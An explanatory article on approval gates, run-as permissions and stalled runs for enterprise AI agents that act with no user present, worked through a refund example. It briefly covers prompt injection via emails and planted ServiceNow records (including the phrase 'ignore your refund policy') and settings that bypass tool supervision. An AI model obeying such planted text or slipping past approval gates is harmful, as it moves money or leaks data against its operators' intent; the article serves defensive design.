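# Approval, escalation and error handling for enterprise AI agents that run with no user present

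## How an agent runs when no person is in the session

An enterprise AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses and carries out steps in a company's systems, such as looking up a customer, filing a ticket, sending an email or paying out money. Salesforce's *Agentic Patterns*, a guide for software architects, defines an agent more loosely as any system that perceives its environment and acts towards a goal. What an agent can do depends on its tools. A tool is a single operation with a name, a description and some inputs, such as "look up an order by its number", and the model chooses between tools largely by their descriptions. Microsoft and Salesforce often call a tool an "action". A session is a series of exchanges that the agent treats as one context. In Agentforce, according to Salesforce's *Invoke Agentforce Agents with Apex and Flow* (2025), the first message creates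 a session ID, and later messages include the same ID so that the agent keeps the earlier messages in context.

Most people know agents from chat, where the agent can ask the user before it does anything risky. Companies now also run agents that start when an email arrives, a record changes or a scheduled time comes. An *unattended run* is one execution started this way, with no user in the session to watch or answer questions. If the agent needs permission for a step or hits an error it can't fix, the company needs another way to get a decision from a person.

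Three platforms show how vendors run agents with no person in the session. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no code and connecting them to other software. Microsoft announced self-starting agents for it in 2024. Agentforce is Salesforce's agent platform, built on the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a business keeps records of its customers and support cases. ServiceNow sells software for service work such as IT tickets and staff requests, and its agents act on those records. ServiceNow (2026) merged its assistant, Now Assist, with two other products in May and renamed the result ServiceNow Otto, though a lot of its documentation still uses the old name.

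### One refund, step by step

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that reads emailed refund requests, looks up the order, pays the refund and replies. Late on a Saturday, a customer writes that a $140 kettle arrived cracked and gives the order number.

The run begins with an *event trigger*, a rule that starts an agent without a user's message, either when something happens in a connected system or at a set time. Here the event is a new email in the refunds mailbox. The trigger then creates a *trigger payload*, a message describing the event to the agent. In Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the payload is plain text or JSON (a text format for structured data) and can include instructions as well as data. The default instruction for a changed database row is "Use content from Body".

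The payload matters more than a chat message because there is no second message. If the customer had left out the order number, a chat agent would ask for it. Salesforce's *Agentic Integration Patterns* treats the payload of an event-driven agent as its complete input, and advises builders to supply enough context at the start and to design actions that return definite results rather than requests for clarification. The guide also warns that attackers can use the payload as a way in. For example, a stranger can write "ignore your refund policy" in the body of an email.

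Next the model reads the payload together with its standing instructions and chooses tools. It can't invent one: in Copilot Studio, the author has to define every action the agent can select. Salesforce happens to use a refund as a worked example, with four tools in a fixed order:

1. Fetch the order from the order system.
2. Check eligibility against the return window, the product category and earlier refunds.
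3. Call the payment gateway, which returns a transaction ID.
4. Update the support case, but only once that ID exists.

The retailer's agent needs a fifth tool, to send the reply. It also runs on Saturday night, when no user is there to see an error message. In Salesforce's version, a user supplies the order ID, and if the payment times out, the agent stops and shows that user a message they can act on.

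Some of the tools can do much more damage than others. Fetching the order and checking eligibility change nothing. The payment moves money, and the reply tells the customer it is on its way, so a mistake in either is hard to undo.

The final step is recording the run. Copilot Studio keeps a step-by-step history of triggers and reactions on its Activity page. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* describes a stored execution plan record that holds the agent's objective, tasks, messages and tool executions. Salesforce recommends carrying the ID of the original event through the whole session, so that staff can trace a disputed payment back to the email that triggered it. A chat user often notices a mistake as it happens, but after an unattended run, staff depend on logs, dashboards and alerts. If nobody has set up an alert, staff may well learn of a wrong refund only when someone complains.

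### What can start an agent

Copilot Studio has a library of triggers for services from Microsoft and some of its partners. An agent can start when someone creates a SharePoint item or a OneDrive file or completes a Planner task, when a row changes in Dataverse (Microsoft's business database), or at regular intervals. The builder can narrow the event with parameters, such as which table to watch, and administrators control which triggers are available. A trigger that fires every 10 minutes sends the agent 144 payloads a day, and each one counts towards the bill.

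Microsoft suggests that builders with several triggers put specific instructions in each payload instead of writing one long set for the whole agent. This is sensible, but Microsoft also warns that payload instructions that conflict with the general ones can cause errors or unexpected results. For example, the refund payload might tell the agent to leave a request open if the order number is missing, while its general instructions tell it to settle every request in one reply. A user in a chat might notice the conflict and correct it, but in an unattended run the model resolves it without that correction, and the retailer learns how only afterwards.

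A new trigger does not start the agent automatically until the builder publishes the agent. Before then, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, the builder tests the trigger by causing the event once, picking the resulting payload from a list and starting the test by hand. After publication, the agent reacts every time the event occurs. Publishing is therefore the last step that requires a person before the agent acts, unless the builder has added another check.

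These triggers originally ran on Power Automate, Microsoft's separate workflow product, and builders had to edit them there. Microsoft scheduled a public preview of native triggers for July 30, 2026. According to its announcement, republished by the IT company itelio, builders can create, test and delete native triggers inside Copilot Studio, and the older triggers keep working. Native triggers can also run with an end user's credentials, while the older ones use only those of the agent's maker.

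ServiceNow ties a trigger to a table of records. The builder chooses the table, sets at least one condition, such as that a request is new and its category is "refund", and then switches the trigger on. A trigger can also run on a schedule, at a set day and time, but a scheduled run takes in only 10 records by default, according to ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an AI agent*. If 40 refund requests are waiting, 30 will stay unprocessed unless a later run picks them up or an administrator has raised the limit.

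The email trigger is a bigger problem for the refund agent, because it works only on replies and a customer's first message is a new email. (ServiceNow's documentation is also inconsistent about which table holds the replies. The page on agents gives sys_email, while *Add a trigger to an agentic workflow*, updated the same day, gives sys_reply, so an administrator may want to check.) One way around the problem is ServiceNow's separate workflow for inbound email, which *Explore Now Assist in Notifications* describes as extracting information from messages, performing actions and drafting responses. *Email to new task creation AI agent* covers another ready-made agent, which turns an email into a task record and never sends email itself. The new record could then satisfy the refund agent's own trigger condition. A builder can also start the refund agent from a flow, a fixed sequence of automated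 steps, and pass it an objective and some context.

In Agentforce, a flow usually starts the agent. Flows are Salesforce's visual automations, and since 2025 both flows and code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language, have been able to call an agent. Salesforce gives builders a flow action for each active agent, with two inputs, a "user message" and an optional session ID. In an unattended run no user has written that message, so the flow fills it in from the event's data. UnofficialSF, a site about Salesforce's automation tools, dates the feature to the Summer '25 release and lists record-triggered flows among those that can contain an agent. For example, when someone creates or edits a support case, the change can start a flow that calls the agent. Salesforce describes a similar chain for events in other systems, in which the outside system publishes an event to Salesforce and a flow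 that subscribes to it calls the agent. Outside software can also call the agent directly, without a flow, through the interface in Salesforce's *Agent API Developer Guide*. Salesforce doesn't support screen flows, which show forms to a person, in autonomous runs.

In the pattern Salesforce describes, an email channel captures each incoming message, parses its text and attachments, tracks the thread and passes everything to the Agentforce agent. Salesforce's example is a sales agent that answers leads. Its August 2026 release notes, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Agentforce Updates & Release Notes*, also mention a Service Email connection for support, where builders can, for example, tell the agent to ignore email disclaimers.

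There is less evidence on running agents on a schedule. *Agentic Patterns* lists scheduled actions among the parts of an event-driven agent but doesn't explain how to set one up. Diabsolut, a Salesforce partner, repeats a release note's claim that an agent can do background work from anywhere that can call a flow or an Apex class. Flows and Apex classes can both run on a schedule, so a nightly flow that collects open refund cases and calls the agent for each one should work.

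The first email can start the refund agent fairly directly in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, but in ServiceNow something else has to process the email first. Whether builders attach a trigger to the agent or call the agent from a flow probably matters more. A flow can include fixed steps before the call, such as "stop if this customer has had three refunds this month", and the wording of the email can't prevent those steps from running. ServiceNow's flow action also lets builders add such steps.

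### Slow requests are a different case

A run is unattended when its session has no user who can answer questions, and the run's length is a poor guide to that. If a support manager asks an agent in chat to work through 300 old refund cases, the job might take two hours. Salesforce has a pattern for slow work like this, in which the caller gets a job number at once and then either checks back or receives a callback when the agent finishes. The manager may be at lunch when the agent has a question, but she asked for the work, the system knows who she is, and she expects to hear back. The kettle refund might take only twenty seconds, but nobody at the retailer asked for it, so its session has no user to answer a question.

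Some products fall between running with a user present and running without one. Salesforce's Long-Horizon Runtime lets an agent pursue a goal over days or weeks, with checkpoints for people. If an employee set the goal, there is someone to ask, though that person may change jobs before the agent finishes.

The customer is the one person waiting for the kettle refund. She isn't in the session, and the agent can reach her only by email. She also should not be the one to approve the refund.

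### What a gate has to do

A *gate* is any mechanism that holds back a proposed action until a condition is met. The condition can be a user's click in the chat, a manager's approval by email, or a rule that the action has to pass. Any gate has to do three things to work in an unattended run.

A gate has to intercept an action after the model chooses a tool and before the tool takes effect. An alert sent after the payment is useful, but it isn't a gate. An instruction telling the agent to check before paying isn't one either, because it only influences the model's choice and can't block a bad one. Salesforce's refund example is a borderline case. The eligibility check comes before the payment, but the agent itself evaluates each result and decides whether the next step can go ahead. If the model misreads the result, the payment tool still runs, unless someone has also built the eligibility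 check into that tool.

The gate also has to send the decision to a person or rule authorized to make it. For the refund, that might be a supervisor with authority over refunds, or a limit that supervisor set in advance, such as automatic approval under $50. A message to whoever built the agent doesn't meet this requirement merely because the system has their address.

An agent that asks for approval also needs a defined result for when no answer comes. This is easy to forget because in a chat the user is normally there to respond. ServiceNow's flow action can run an agent in supervised mode, where the builder names a support user to review and authorize the work. According to ServiceNow, the flow in its example pauses until that user responds in the assistant's panel, and none of the action's inputs sets a deadline for the response. If a retailer's agent needs approval for a refund and the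 support user is away until Wednesday, the refund waits until then. Before the agent goes live, the retailer has to decide what happens when a request goes unanswered. After a day, it could hold the refund and send the case to a second supervisor, or it could let small refunds go through without approval.

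## Whose permissions the agent uses

To refund the customer for the cracked kettle, the agent must sign in to the payment system with an account. The account whose permissions an agent uses during a run is its *run-as identity*. A permission is a lasting property of an account, such as being able to read orders or issue refunds, whereas an approval is a decision that one particular action should happen now, such as paying this customer $140. A refunds supervisor has permission to pay every refund in the queue, but she still reviews each one and rejects some.

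In chat, permission and approval tend to come together. When a clerk tells the agent to refund an order, the agent signs in as the clerk, and her request roughly serves as approval. If the payment system needs a fresh sign-in, she types her password. On Saturday night nobody is there to do that, so the retailer has to choose the account in advance and let the agent use it on every run, including runs that start from emails no employee has read. That choice determines what the agent can do, but it leaves open whether the agent should pay for this kettle.

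### Copilot Studio and the maker's sign-in

In Copilot Studio, an agent has usually used the account of the person who built it, whom Microsoft calls the maker. Copilot Studio stores this person's sign-in, known as *maker credentials*, in the agent's connections and uses it when the agent acts. The original event triggers use only these credentials, and according to Microsoft, an agent can run by itself only if every action that needs a sign-in uses them too. If an action requires the user's sign-in instead, the agent sends a message asking for it. With no user to answer, the agent can't continue the session, and the refund isn't completed.

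Suppose an analyst at the retailer built the refund agent. Microsoft lets her attach triggers only to events in systems she can access. Her account's permissions also limit what each tool can do, so an order lookup returns any order she can see, which may well be all of them.

Before the analyst publishes the agent, Copilot Studio warns her that it uses her credentials. Other people who use the agent may therefore reach data and systems they aren't authorized to access. The retailer might also make the refund agent available in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat product, so that staff can ask about open cases. A temporary warehouse worker could then get a customer's order history through the analyst's account, or ask the agent to pay a refund. The warning is only a reminder, and it goes to the analyst, who already has the access.

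Some makers want this arrangement. In January 2026, Duffy wrote on a Microsoft forum that he wanted teammates who had no ServiceNow connection to get answers from ServiceNow data through his own read-only access. The agent kept prompting them to sign in until he found a setting on the tool that controls which credentials it uses. Read-only access limits the damage, but in effect Duffy was deciding who else could see the data, which is normally the ServiceNow administrator's job.

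### End-user triggers and the block on maker credentials

Microsoft has announced two ways to rely less on maker credentials, and both have slipped. One is a trigger that runs on an end user's credentials. Microsoft planned it for June 2, 2025, according to a notice Ferreira reposted in *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*. The maker would build and share the agent, and each user would then switch it on with their own credentials to have it work in the background on their behalf. The July 2026 notice that itelio republished announced much the same feature again, this time as a preview. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) lists general release for January 2027. A retailer building its agent in December 2026 should therefore treat these triggers as a preview feature.

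The "end user" is an employee, so the customer with the broken kettle never supplies credentials. The feature fits work that belongs to one employee, such as sorting her own inbox. It fits a shared refunds mailbox less well, because the retailer would still have to choose which clerk's account the agent uses. That clerk would agree once, when she switches the agent on, to everything it later does in her name. This is better than using the analyst's account if the clerk's access is narrower and refunds are part of her job, but she still won't have seen Saturday's email when she agrees.

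The other change is a setting that lets administrators block maker credentials altogether. M365 Admin's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* relayed a planned general availability date of September 19, 2025. Notices republished by itelio then moved the date to October 30 and later to August 25, 2026. The delays matter less than they seem to, since Microsoft's release plan lists a public preview from September 3, 2025. The case for the block is fairly strong because, as Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) explains, it helps prevent unauthorized access and comply with data protection laws such as Europe's GDPR.

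However, the block effectively disables an unattended agent. By default, makers can choose either their own credentials or the end user's. According to Microsoft's instructions, once an administrator removes the maker option, every tool of every agent in the affected environment requires an end user's sign-in, including agents already running. (An environment is a separate workspace with its own data, agents and settings.) Scheduled and background agents then fail because they lack credentials. If an administrator at the retailer turns on the block on Friday afternoon to protect the agents that staff chat with, the kettle refund will fail on Saturday night.

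Microsoft also states in its instructions that all triggers must involve an active user. That seems to rule out the new end-user triggers, which are supposed to run in the background, so a company that wants both should test them together first. It is safer to keep unattended agents in a separate environment and block maker credentials where staff use agents in chat. The administrator has to plan this carefully, because a setting for a group of environments overrides the setting for any single environment in it.

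Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes another planned check, a narrower one that would prevent makers from sharing agents and flows that rely on maker credentials or other unsafe identities. The roadmap scheduled its general release for September 2026. In principle, the check would block the warehouse worker's route into the order system without affecting a refund agent that nobody shares.

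### An account that belongs to the agent

A company can give an agent its own account instead of having it use an employee's. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced agent accounts for Copilot Studio in October, for agents that belong to the organization and outlast any one employee's time in a job. With maker credentials, an agent that signs in as the analyst will probably stop working if she leaves and the retailer closes her account. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* describes the agent's account as a Microsoft 365 account with a directory profile, a place in the organization chart, and limited permissions in Teams and Outlook. The refund agent could read its mailbox and send replies as itself, but it would still need a way to sign in to the payment gateway, which is a different system.

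An agent can have its own ID without acting under its own permissions. Microsoft's *New and improved* reports that since July 2026 Copilot Studio has automatically created an Entra Agent ID for every new agent in Microsoft Entra, the company's service for managing identities and sign-ins. But Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that the ID doesn't change how the agent authenticates. Access rules placed on the ID take effect only when the agent runs in Teams. Elsewhere, the connectors use their existing sign-in method. Entra does show which connectors the agent is set up to use, but that list wouldn't include a payment tool that the retailer added through a custom connector. An administrator who sees the refund agent listed in Entra under its own name might therefore not realize that it can still pay refunds through the analyst's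 connection.

An agent user in Dataverse does change what the agent can access. In the preview described in Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026), an administrator adds the agent to a Dataverse environment as a user and gives it a security role made for its task. Microsoft's example is a sales agent that can read and update eligible leads but can't open unrelated tables or sensitive fields. The refund agent's role could be similarly limited to orders and refund cases. The logs would then show its changes under its own name, so staff investigating a wrong refund could tell whether the analyst or her agent had made it.

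Microsoft advises creating a full user account for an agent only when it needs to act as a user or to reach something that only user accounts can open. This seems right, since each new account adds permissions that somebody has to review.

### ServiceNow's roles and masks

ServiceNow controls who may start an agent separately from what the agent may do. An access control list (ACL) lists the roles (named bundles of permissions) that a user needs to start the agent. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* states that these ACLs have no effect on what the agent can do once it is running. A separate setting, called user identity or "Run as", determines the agent's permissions. The default is *dynamic user*, which gives the agent the identity and roles of whoever or whatever started it. The alternative is an *AI user*, a dedicated account whose roles stay the same no matter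 who starts the run.

*Role masking* narrows what a dynamic user can do. The builder lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent gets only the listed roles that the user who started it also holds. Suppose the refund agent's list contains "order reader" and "refund clerk". If a system administrator who has both roles plus full administrative rights starts the agent, it runs with just those two roles. If a trainee who holds only "order reader" starts it, it gets only that role. ServiceNow doesn't apply masks to an AI user, so somebody has to keep that account's roles narrow from the start.

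An agent often runs inside an agentic workflow, ServiceNow's name for a larger process that can call several agents. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* gives the order in which the platform then checks access:

1. It compares the roles of the session that started the run with the workflow's ACL.
2. It applies the workflow's role mask, if there is one.
3. It compares the remaining roles with the agent's ACL.
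4. It applies the agent's own mask.
5. It compares what is left with the ACL of the tool, if the tool has one.
6. If the tool is a skill (a packaged AI task) with a mask, it applies that mask too.

If the workflow and every agent in it run as dynamic users, the set of roles can only shrink. But if the agent at step 4 runs as an AI user, it gets all of that account's roles, however few were left after the workflow's mask. A workflow with only the "order reader" role could therefore start an agent that pays refunds, as long as that role satisfies the agent's ACL. The builder may want this, since ServiceNow intends AI users for agents that need more privileges than the person starting them has. But someone who reviews only the workflow's mask will underestimate what the run can do.

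When an automatic trigger starts the agent, ServiceNow describes the context as a system session. Masks still apply, but the roles a dynamic user inherits no longer come from someone who asked for the work. An employee's own roles limit what she can get the agent to do in a chat, while the limit in a triggered run depends on how the administrator configured the trigger.

That configuration has confused some customers. In *Triggers for AI Agents*, Ayman (2025) describes building an agent to suggest fixes for new incidents, which are ServiceNow's records of IT problems. The trigger had a required "Run as" field. The choices included the person who made the request and the person assigned to the work, but a new incident may not have an assignee yet, and Ayman wanted a system user instead. The May 2025 release was supposed to let builders pick the user with a script, but a customer who had installed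 one of the patches wrote in June that the option wasn't there.

It isn't obvious how the "Run as" user and the system session interact to determine which roles the refund agent has. A builder can find out by running a test with a user who lacks a required role, because ServiceNow lets administrators trace a failure to the ACL or mask that caused it. Flows have an additional permission called invoke_from_ai, which Estéfano describes in an article on ServiceNow's site. It controls whether a user may have AI call a particular flow. The check applies to the user who triggered the AI, not to the agent, so the builder also needs to know which user the platform treats as having triggered it.

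### The agent user in Agentforce

An Agentforce agent reads and changes records as a Salesforce user, and administrators limit it through the same permission system they use for employees. According to a reply on Trailhead, Salesforce's training and community site, autonomous agents and customer service agents run as a dedicated agent user, not as the customer they serve. Another reply there says that if a person has logged in to Salesforce to reach the agent, the agent runs as that person. Nobody logs in to a flow, so a refund agent started by a flow most likely runs as its agent user.

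An administrator can give this user permission sets, which are bundles of permissions added to an account, and use sharing rules to control which records it sees. The refund agent needs to read orders and update cases, but it does not need to delete either. Salesforce's training material warns that an agent can read any data its permissions allow and may use whatever seems relevant. Salesforce therefore suggests building a flow that fetches specific data and telling the agent to use only that data. In the kettle case, the flow would return one order and nothing else about the customer.

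The flow that starts the agent can have much wider permissions than the agent itself. UnofficialSF's *Understanding the ‘Automated Process User’ & the ‘Default Workflow User’* explains that when a record change starts a flow, the flow's running user is the person who made the change, even if someone else owns the record. Scheduled flows aren't started by a person's change, and Salesforce first ran them as a hidden account that didn't appear among its permission sets.

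The running user's permissions may not limit the flow, however. Salesforce's *Guide to Determining Flow Running User and Its Execution Context* distinguishes user context, where those permissions apply, from two kinds of system context. In the first kind, the flow can read and change all data but must follow the rules on who may see which records. In the second, it ignores those rules too. Flows that start from a record change or a schedule always run in this second kind, according to *Assign permissions to Flows*, a help page from the software company Sage. So when a junior clerk edits a refund case, the flow that starts can read every record in the system and copy what it finds into the message that starts the agent. The agent user's permissions limit what the agent can look up for itself, but they don't filter the information that the flow passes to it.

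The agent's actions have a similar gap. Obsidian Security, which sells protection for business software, warns that actions written in Apex and running in system mode bypass the user's permissions. The company has an interest in finding such problems, but its warning is consistent with how Salesforce describes system context for flows. If the retailer's refund action works this way, removing the agent user's refund permissions may not stop the refunds. The retailer would have to change the action or remove it from the agent's list of tools.

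### A caller who can't approve anything

Say the retailer uses ServiceNow and a shop assistant reports an incident because a customer's refund is stuck. The incident form records her as the caller. An agent has a tool that can release stuck refunds, and its builder has set the trigger to run as the caller. The shop assistant has no role that lets her release or approve refunds. If the agent runs as a dynamic user with her roles, it will fail at one of the ACL checks, perhaps before it starts.

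This failure is correct, since she couldn't release the refund herself. But the agent looks broken to its builder, and the quick fix is to run it as an AI user that has the refund role. The agent then works no matter who reported the incident. However, there is still no approval step, so any employee who can file an incident may be able to get a refund released. ServiceNow's supervised mode can add that step by having a human reviewer decide.

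Suppose instead that the caller is the finance director, who has the refund role. Every check passes, the agent releases the money, and the records may well connect the payment to her, even though she only reported a stuck refund. I expect this case to cause more trouble than the shop assistant's, which at least produces an error that someone can investigate.

### An outsider's email and an employee's access

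The sender of the kettle email has no account at the retailer, so she can't search its orders or issue a payment, but the agent that reads her email can do both with the analyst's sign-in. If her email also asks for every order sent to a certain address, the order system receives a valid request from an employee's account, and the agent could then include the results in its reply. Microsoft warns that trigger payloads can contain sensitive information that an agent then copies elsewhere. The same can happen with information the agent looks up.

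Planted text can reach an agent through business records as well as email. The Hacker News reported that the security company AppOmni found that text planted in ServiceNow records can redirect agents. By default, these agents act with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of the text's author. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended. That is accurate as far as permissions go, because the account had access to what the agent used, but the user never asked for the actions described in the planted text.

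A dedicated account with few permissions reduces the harm. If the refund agent's account can open only orders that have a refund case, a request for other customers' orders will mostly fail. Giving the agent fewer tools helps for the same reason. Neither measure protects the retailer from a customer who lies about a kettle, because the agent must have permission to pay refunds, and it uses the same permission to pay a false claim as a true one.

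## Why a confirmation prompt fails when no user is present

A person who reads the kettle email before the payment goes out might remember that the same customer claimed a cracked kettle last month. *In-session confirmation* is a gate that gives the user a chance to catch this, because the agent asks for approval in the conversation where it is running. For example, when a clerk requests a refund, the agent replies that it is about to pay $140 on a particular order, and it doesn't pay until she clicks a button or types "yes".

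There is a short argument that this gate can't work on Saturday night:

1. The prompt appears in the agent's session.
2. Nobody reads the session of an unattended run.
3. The run can't get past the prompt without a reply.

If all of this is true, the agent never pays the refund, and the builder eventually removes the prompt so that it can. Glean, a workplace search company whose product also runs agents, acknowledges this problem in its own product in *Run actions without user confirmation*. Its agents need a user's approval before they change anything, which blocks background and scheduled agents because no user is there to approve.

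A vendor can, however, design the gate so that an unanswered prompt doesn't stop the run. Creatio, which sells CRM and automation software, pauses the agent and sends the request to a reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the agent receives a refusal and continues without the tool, according to Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation*. The customer still doesn't get her $140, but the agent could email her that the refund needs a review.

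### Runs that stop at "Waiting for user"

Each tool in Copilot Studio has a setting called "Ask the end user before running". It is off by default, although Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* recommends it for sensitive or regulated work and for changes made on a user's behalf. The article describes the setting as part of the end user's chat and doesn't explain what it does when an event trigger starts the agent. If the analyst turns it on for the payment tool, the agent will most likely put its question in a session that nobody has open.

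Builders have reported unattended runs that stopped in a similar way. The blog post *Copilot Studio Autonomous Agents* describes an agent that was supposed to create a ServiceNow incident when an email arrived and then reply with the incident number. The run stopped with the status "Waiting for user" before the agent created the incident or replied. The blogger then changed a setting on the incident-creation tool to "Write the response with generative AI". The next run created the incident but stopped at the reply tool with the same status. After the blogger changed the same setting on that tool, the agent processed a test email from start to finish.

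It's not clear why this worked. Microsoft lists the setting among the options for what an agent does after a tool has finished, though its name might suggest that the model now fills in missing information. The setting controls how the agent presents the result, so going by that description, it shouldn't unblock a tool that never ran. A builder with the same problem can try the change, but its success in one agent doesn't show what that agent was waiting for.

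The same status has also been reported for other reasons. In April 2025, CIAOPS's *Copilot agent stuck on Waiting for user* described an agent whose transcript contained two buttons that did nothing. The blogger took this for a bug and worked around it by using the browser's developer tools to find the web address behind the button. The prompt was in the session, but someone read it only because the builder had gone looking for the fault. 365 Community's *What you need to know when building Autonomous Agent in Copilot Studio* attributes the status mainly to a sign-in problem, in which connections are missing or need to be set up again.

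Staff can therefore tell from "Waiting for user" that a run has stopped, but not what kind of answer would restart it. They have to open the run to find out. If the retailer finds six refunds with this status on Monday morning, it shouldn't assume that all six need approval.

### Missing data and missing approval

An agent may stop to ask for information it lacks or for permission to do something. In Copilot Studio, the model by default fills in a tool's inputs from whatever context it has, such as the text of an email. If it can't find a suitable value, it writes a question for the user. If the kettle email doesn't include an order number, the agent asks for it, and the customer is most likely to know. If the email does include the number and the agent asks whether it may pay $140, a refunds supervisor should answer.

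A builder can often prevent an agent from asking questions about data. Microsoft lets builders give an input a fixed value or a formula instead of leaving it to the model. That would work for a refund's currency, which is probably the same every time. It won't work for the order number, so the agent needs another way to end the run, such as emailing the customer for the number and leaving the case open. The customer's reply can then start a new run.

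Makers can also limit how many times the agent repeats a question and choose what it does if the user never gives a valid answer. These settings seem meant for a user who types something unusable. In an unattended run nobody answers, and Microsoft doesn't explain whether silence counts as a failed attempt.

A model told never to ask questions may guess instead. For example, it may choose the customer's most recent order and refund a $600 coffee machine rather than the kettle. A wrong guess may be worse than a stalled run, because a customer whose refund stalls will probably write again, but one who mistakenly receives $600 may not.

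Approval requires a person's judgment, which more data can't replace. An agent can know the order number, the price and the return window and still need a supervisor, because the retailer wants her to judge whether to believe the claim. If the builder stops the agent from asking her, nobody makes that judgment.

### Microsoft's planned approval switch

Microsoft plans a stricter gate for Copilot Studio, according to a roadmap entry published on September 1 (Microsoft, 2026). A maker will be able to turn it on for a specific tool in a specific agent. When the agent tries to use that tool, the call will pause and a request will describe what the agent intends to do. A person can then approve the call once, approve it for the session, or deny it. Microsoft's examples of suitable actions include sending emails and processing payments, the refund agent's two riskiest steps.

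The gate works independently of the agent's instructions, so a customer who writes "approval is not needed for this order" can't switch it off.

The harder problem is getting the request to somebody. Microsoft plans to show it in the channel where the agent is deployed, including Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a clerk chatting with the agent in Teams would see it there. But the kettle run starts from a mailbox, and the agent may not be deployed in any chat channel. Even if the retailer has also put the agent in Teams, it isn't obvious whose chat would receive a request from a run that nobody in Teams started. Microsoft doesn't address unattended runs or mention a deadline in the entry.

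The option to approve for the session also makes more sense in chat. A clerk working through 20 refunds could approve the first and let the agent pay the other 19 without asking, though she may then never look at them. If each email starts its own session, approving one refund doesn't approve the next. Glean is stricter with the writes it asks about. Its *Human in the loop experience for actions* describes a separate confirmation step for each change in a run, so that an early mistake doesn't carry through to later steps. The refund agent pays the customer, updates the case and sends the reply, so there are three points where its run can stop if nobody is there to answer.

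The roadmap gives September 2026 for the switch's general availability but lists it as "in development". There is no clear sign that Microsoft has released it since. The retailer should check whether the switch appears in its environment and, if it does, turn it on for the payment tool and send the agent a test email. If the confirmation request doesn't reach anyone, the switch will protect the retailer's money on Saturday night but also block every legitimate refund.

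### Supervised and autonomous tools in ServiceNow

ServiceNow gives each tool an execution mode. A *supervised* tool needs human approval before it runs, and an *autonomous* tool does not. Builders choose the mode when they create the tool, and ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* suggests supervision for sensitive or critical actions. For the kettle, the builder could make the order lookup autonomous and the payment supervised, so the agent would have the order details ready before it needed someone to approve the payment.

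ServiceNow sometimes shows approval requests where staff can find them. In its customer service product, a workflow that needs input produces an alert with a Review button, which opens the waiting plan in a tab, according to ServiceNow's *In-product trigger for agentic AI in Customer Service Management*. ServiceNow supports this whether an agent or a person started the workflow. A clerk who opens the kettle case on Monday could therefore see the request during her normal work. This is much better than a transcript that only the builder knows about, but it still relies on someone opening the right case, and that person may not have the authority to approve a refund.

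An administrator can also override supervision with a system property, sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override, which allows agentic workflows to run fully autonomously, whatever modes the builders chose for the tools inside them. ServiceNow leaves it off by default. It is unclear from ServiceNow's description whether turning it on changes every workflow at once or only makes the option available for each one. If it changes every workflow, an administrator at the retailer who turns it on so that a harmless workflow can sort tickets overnight could also remove the approval step from the payment tool.

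The flow action that starts an agent has its own execution mode. ServiceNow states that in autonomous mode, the action runs the agent without any user input or approval. Read literally, this means that a flow's setting could bypass supervision on a tool that its builder had marked as supervised. Someone who reviews only the tool's page would miss both the flow's setting and the system property, so the retailer needs to test the payment tool through the same route that the Saturday run will take.

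An agent running in a mode called "autonomous" may still stop and wait for a person. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking product Jira, offers supervised and autonomous modes for its Request Resolver agent. According to Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver*, the agent pauses at certain steps in both modes until a team member intervenes.

### The trigger that seemed not to fire

A waiting prompt can look like a broken trigger. *ServiceNow AI Agent Trigger Issue* (YashKumarV, August 2025) describes an agent that was supposed to start whenever someone created an incident. The trigger was active and its condition and roles looked right, but the agent didn't start as expected. YashKumarV then called the agent from a script, which worked once, but a second attempt on the same record failed without a visible error. The log showed that the run-as user already had "an open or in progress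 agent conversation" for that record.

Two days later YashKumarV reported that the trigger had fired once and then stopped. YashKumarV then switched the tools from supervised to autonomous and reported that the trigger worked.

The simplest explanation is that the first run started properly, reached a supervised tool and waited for an answer. Its conversation stayed open, so ServiceNow would not start another for the same user and record. Two people on the forum gave roughly the first half of this explanation. One said the tool ran when someone submitted an incident, so nobody could interact with it. The other said builders can keep supervision but shouldn't then expect the trigger to work automatically.

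A third reply, signed Travis, offered a different explanation. YashKumarV had set the trigger to run as the incident's caller, and most callers don't have the roles to run an agentic workflow or answer a supervised tool's confirmation prompt. If that was the cause, the problem was the choice of approver, and YashKumarV might have been able to keep the tools supervised by choosing a run-as user with the right roles.

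YashKumarV wrote that the error also appeared after creating another incident, which doesn't fit the simple explanation very well. A new incident is a new record, so an open conversation about the old one shouldn't block it if the log message means what it appears to mean. Perhaps the tests reused a record, or ServiceNow's check was broader than the message suggests.

One person's report can show that this happened on one system in one version of the software, but not how often supervised tools block triggers or whether ServiceNow has changed the behaviour since. YashKumarV didn't report checking for a pending approval before changing the mode, and the result of that check would have been the most useful evidence. A builder with the same symptom could keep the tools supervised, change the run-as user to someone with the necessary roles, and look for an approval request in that person's assistant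 panel. If one appears and the run continues after approval, Travis was probably right.

The error could affect the refund agent even if the trigger is fine. While the first run is waiting for approval, the customer might send a photograph of the cracked kettle. If the photograph updates the same case and triggers the agent again under the same user, ServiceNow may reject the new run. The supervisor would then decide on the refund request without the photograph, which is the best evidence for it.

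### Agentforce's confirmation setting

Each agent action in Salesforce has a "Require user confirmation" switch. Salesforce's *Exercise 3*, a training exercise for developers, has the builder turn it on for three actions that escalate, comment on and close support cases. The agent then restates the case and the intended change, and waits for approval before it runs the flow behind the action. Salesforce calls this an important guardrail for any action that changes records, but the switch is off by default.

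Confirmation can't catch every mistake. An agent might ask to escalate a case it has already escalated, and a busy user might agree. In the exercise, Salesforce therefore has the builder add a variable that records the first escalation, along with an instruction not to repeat it.

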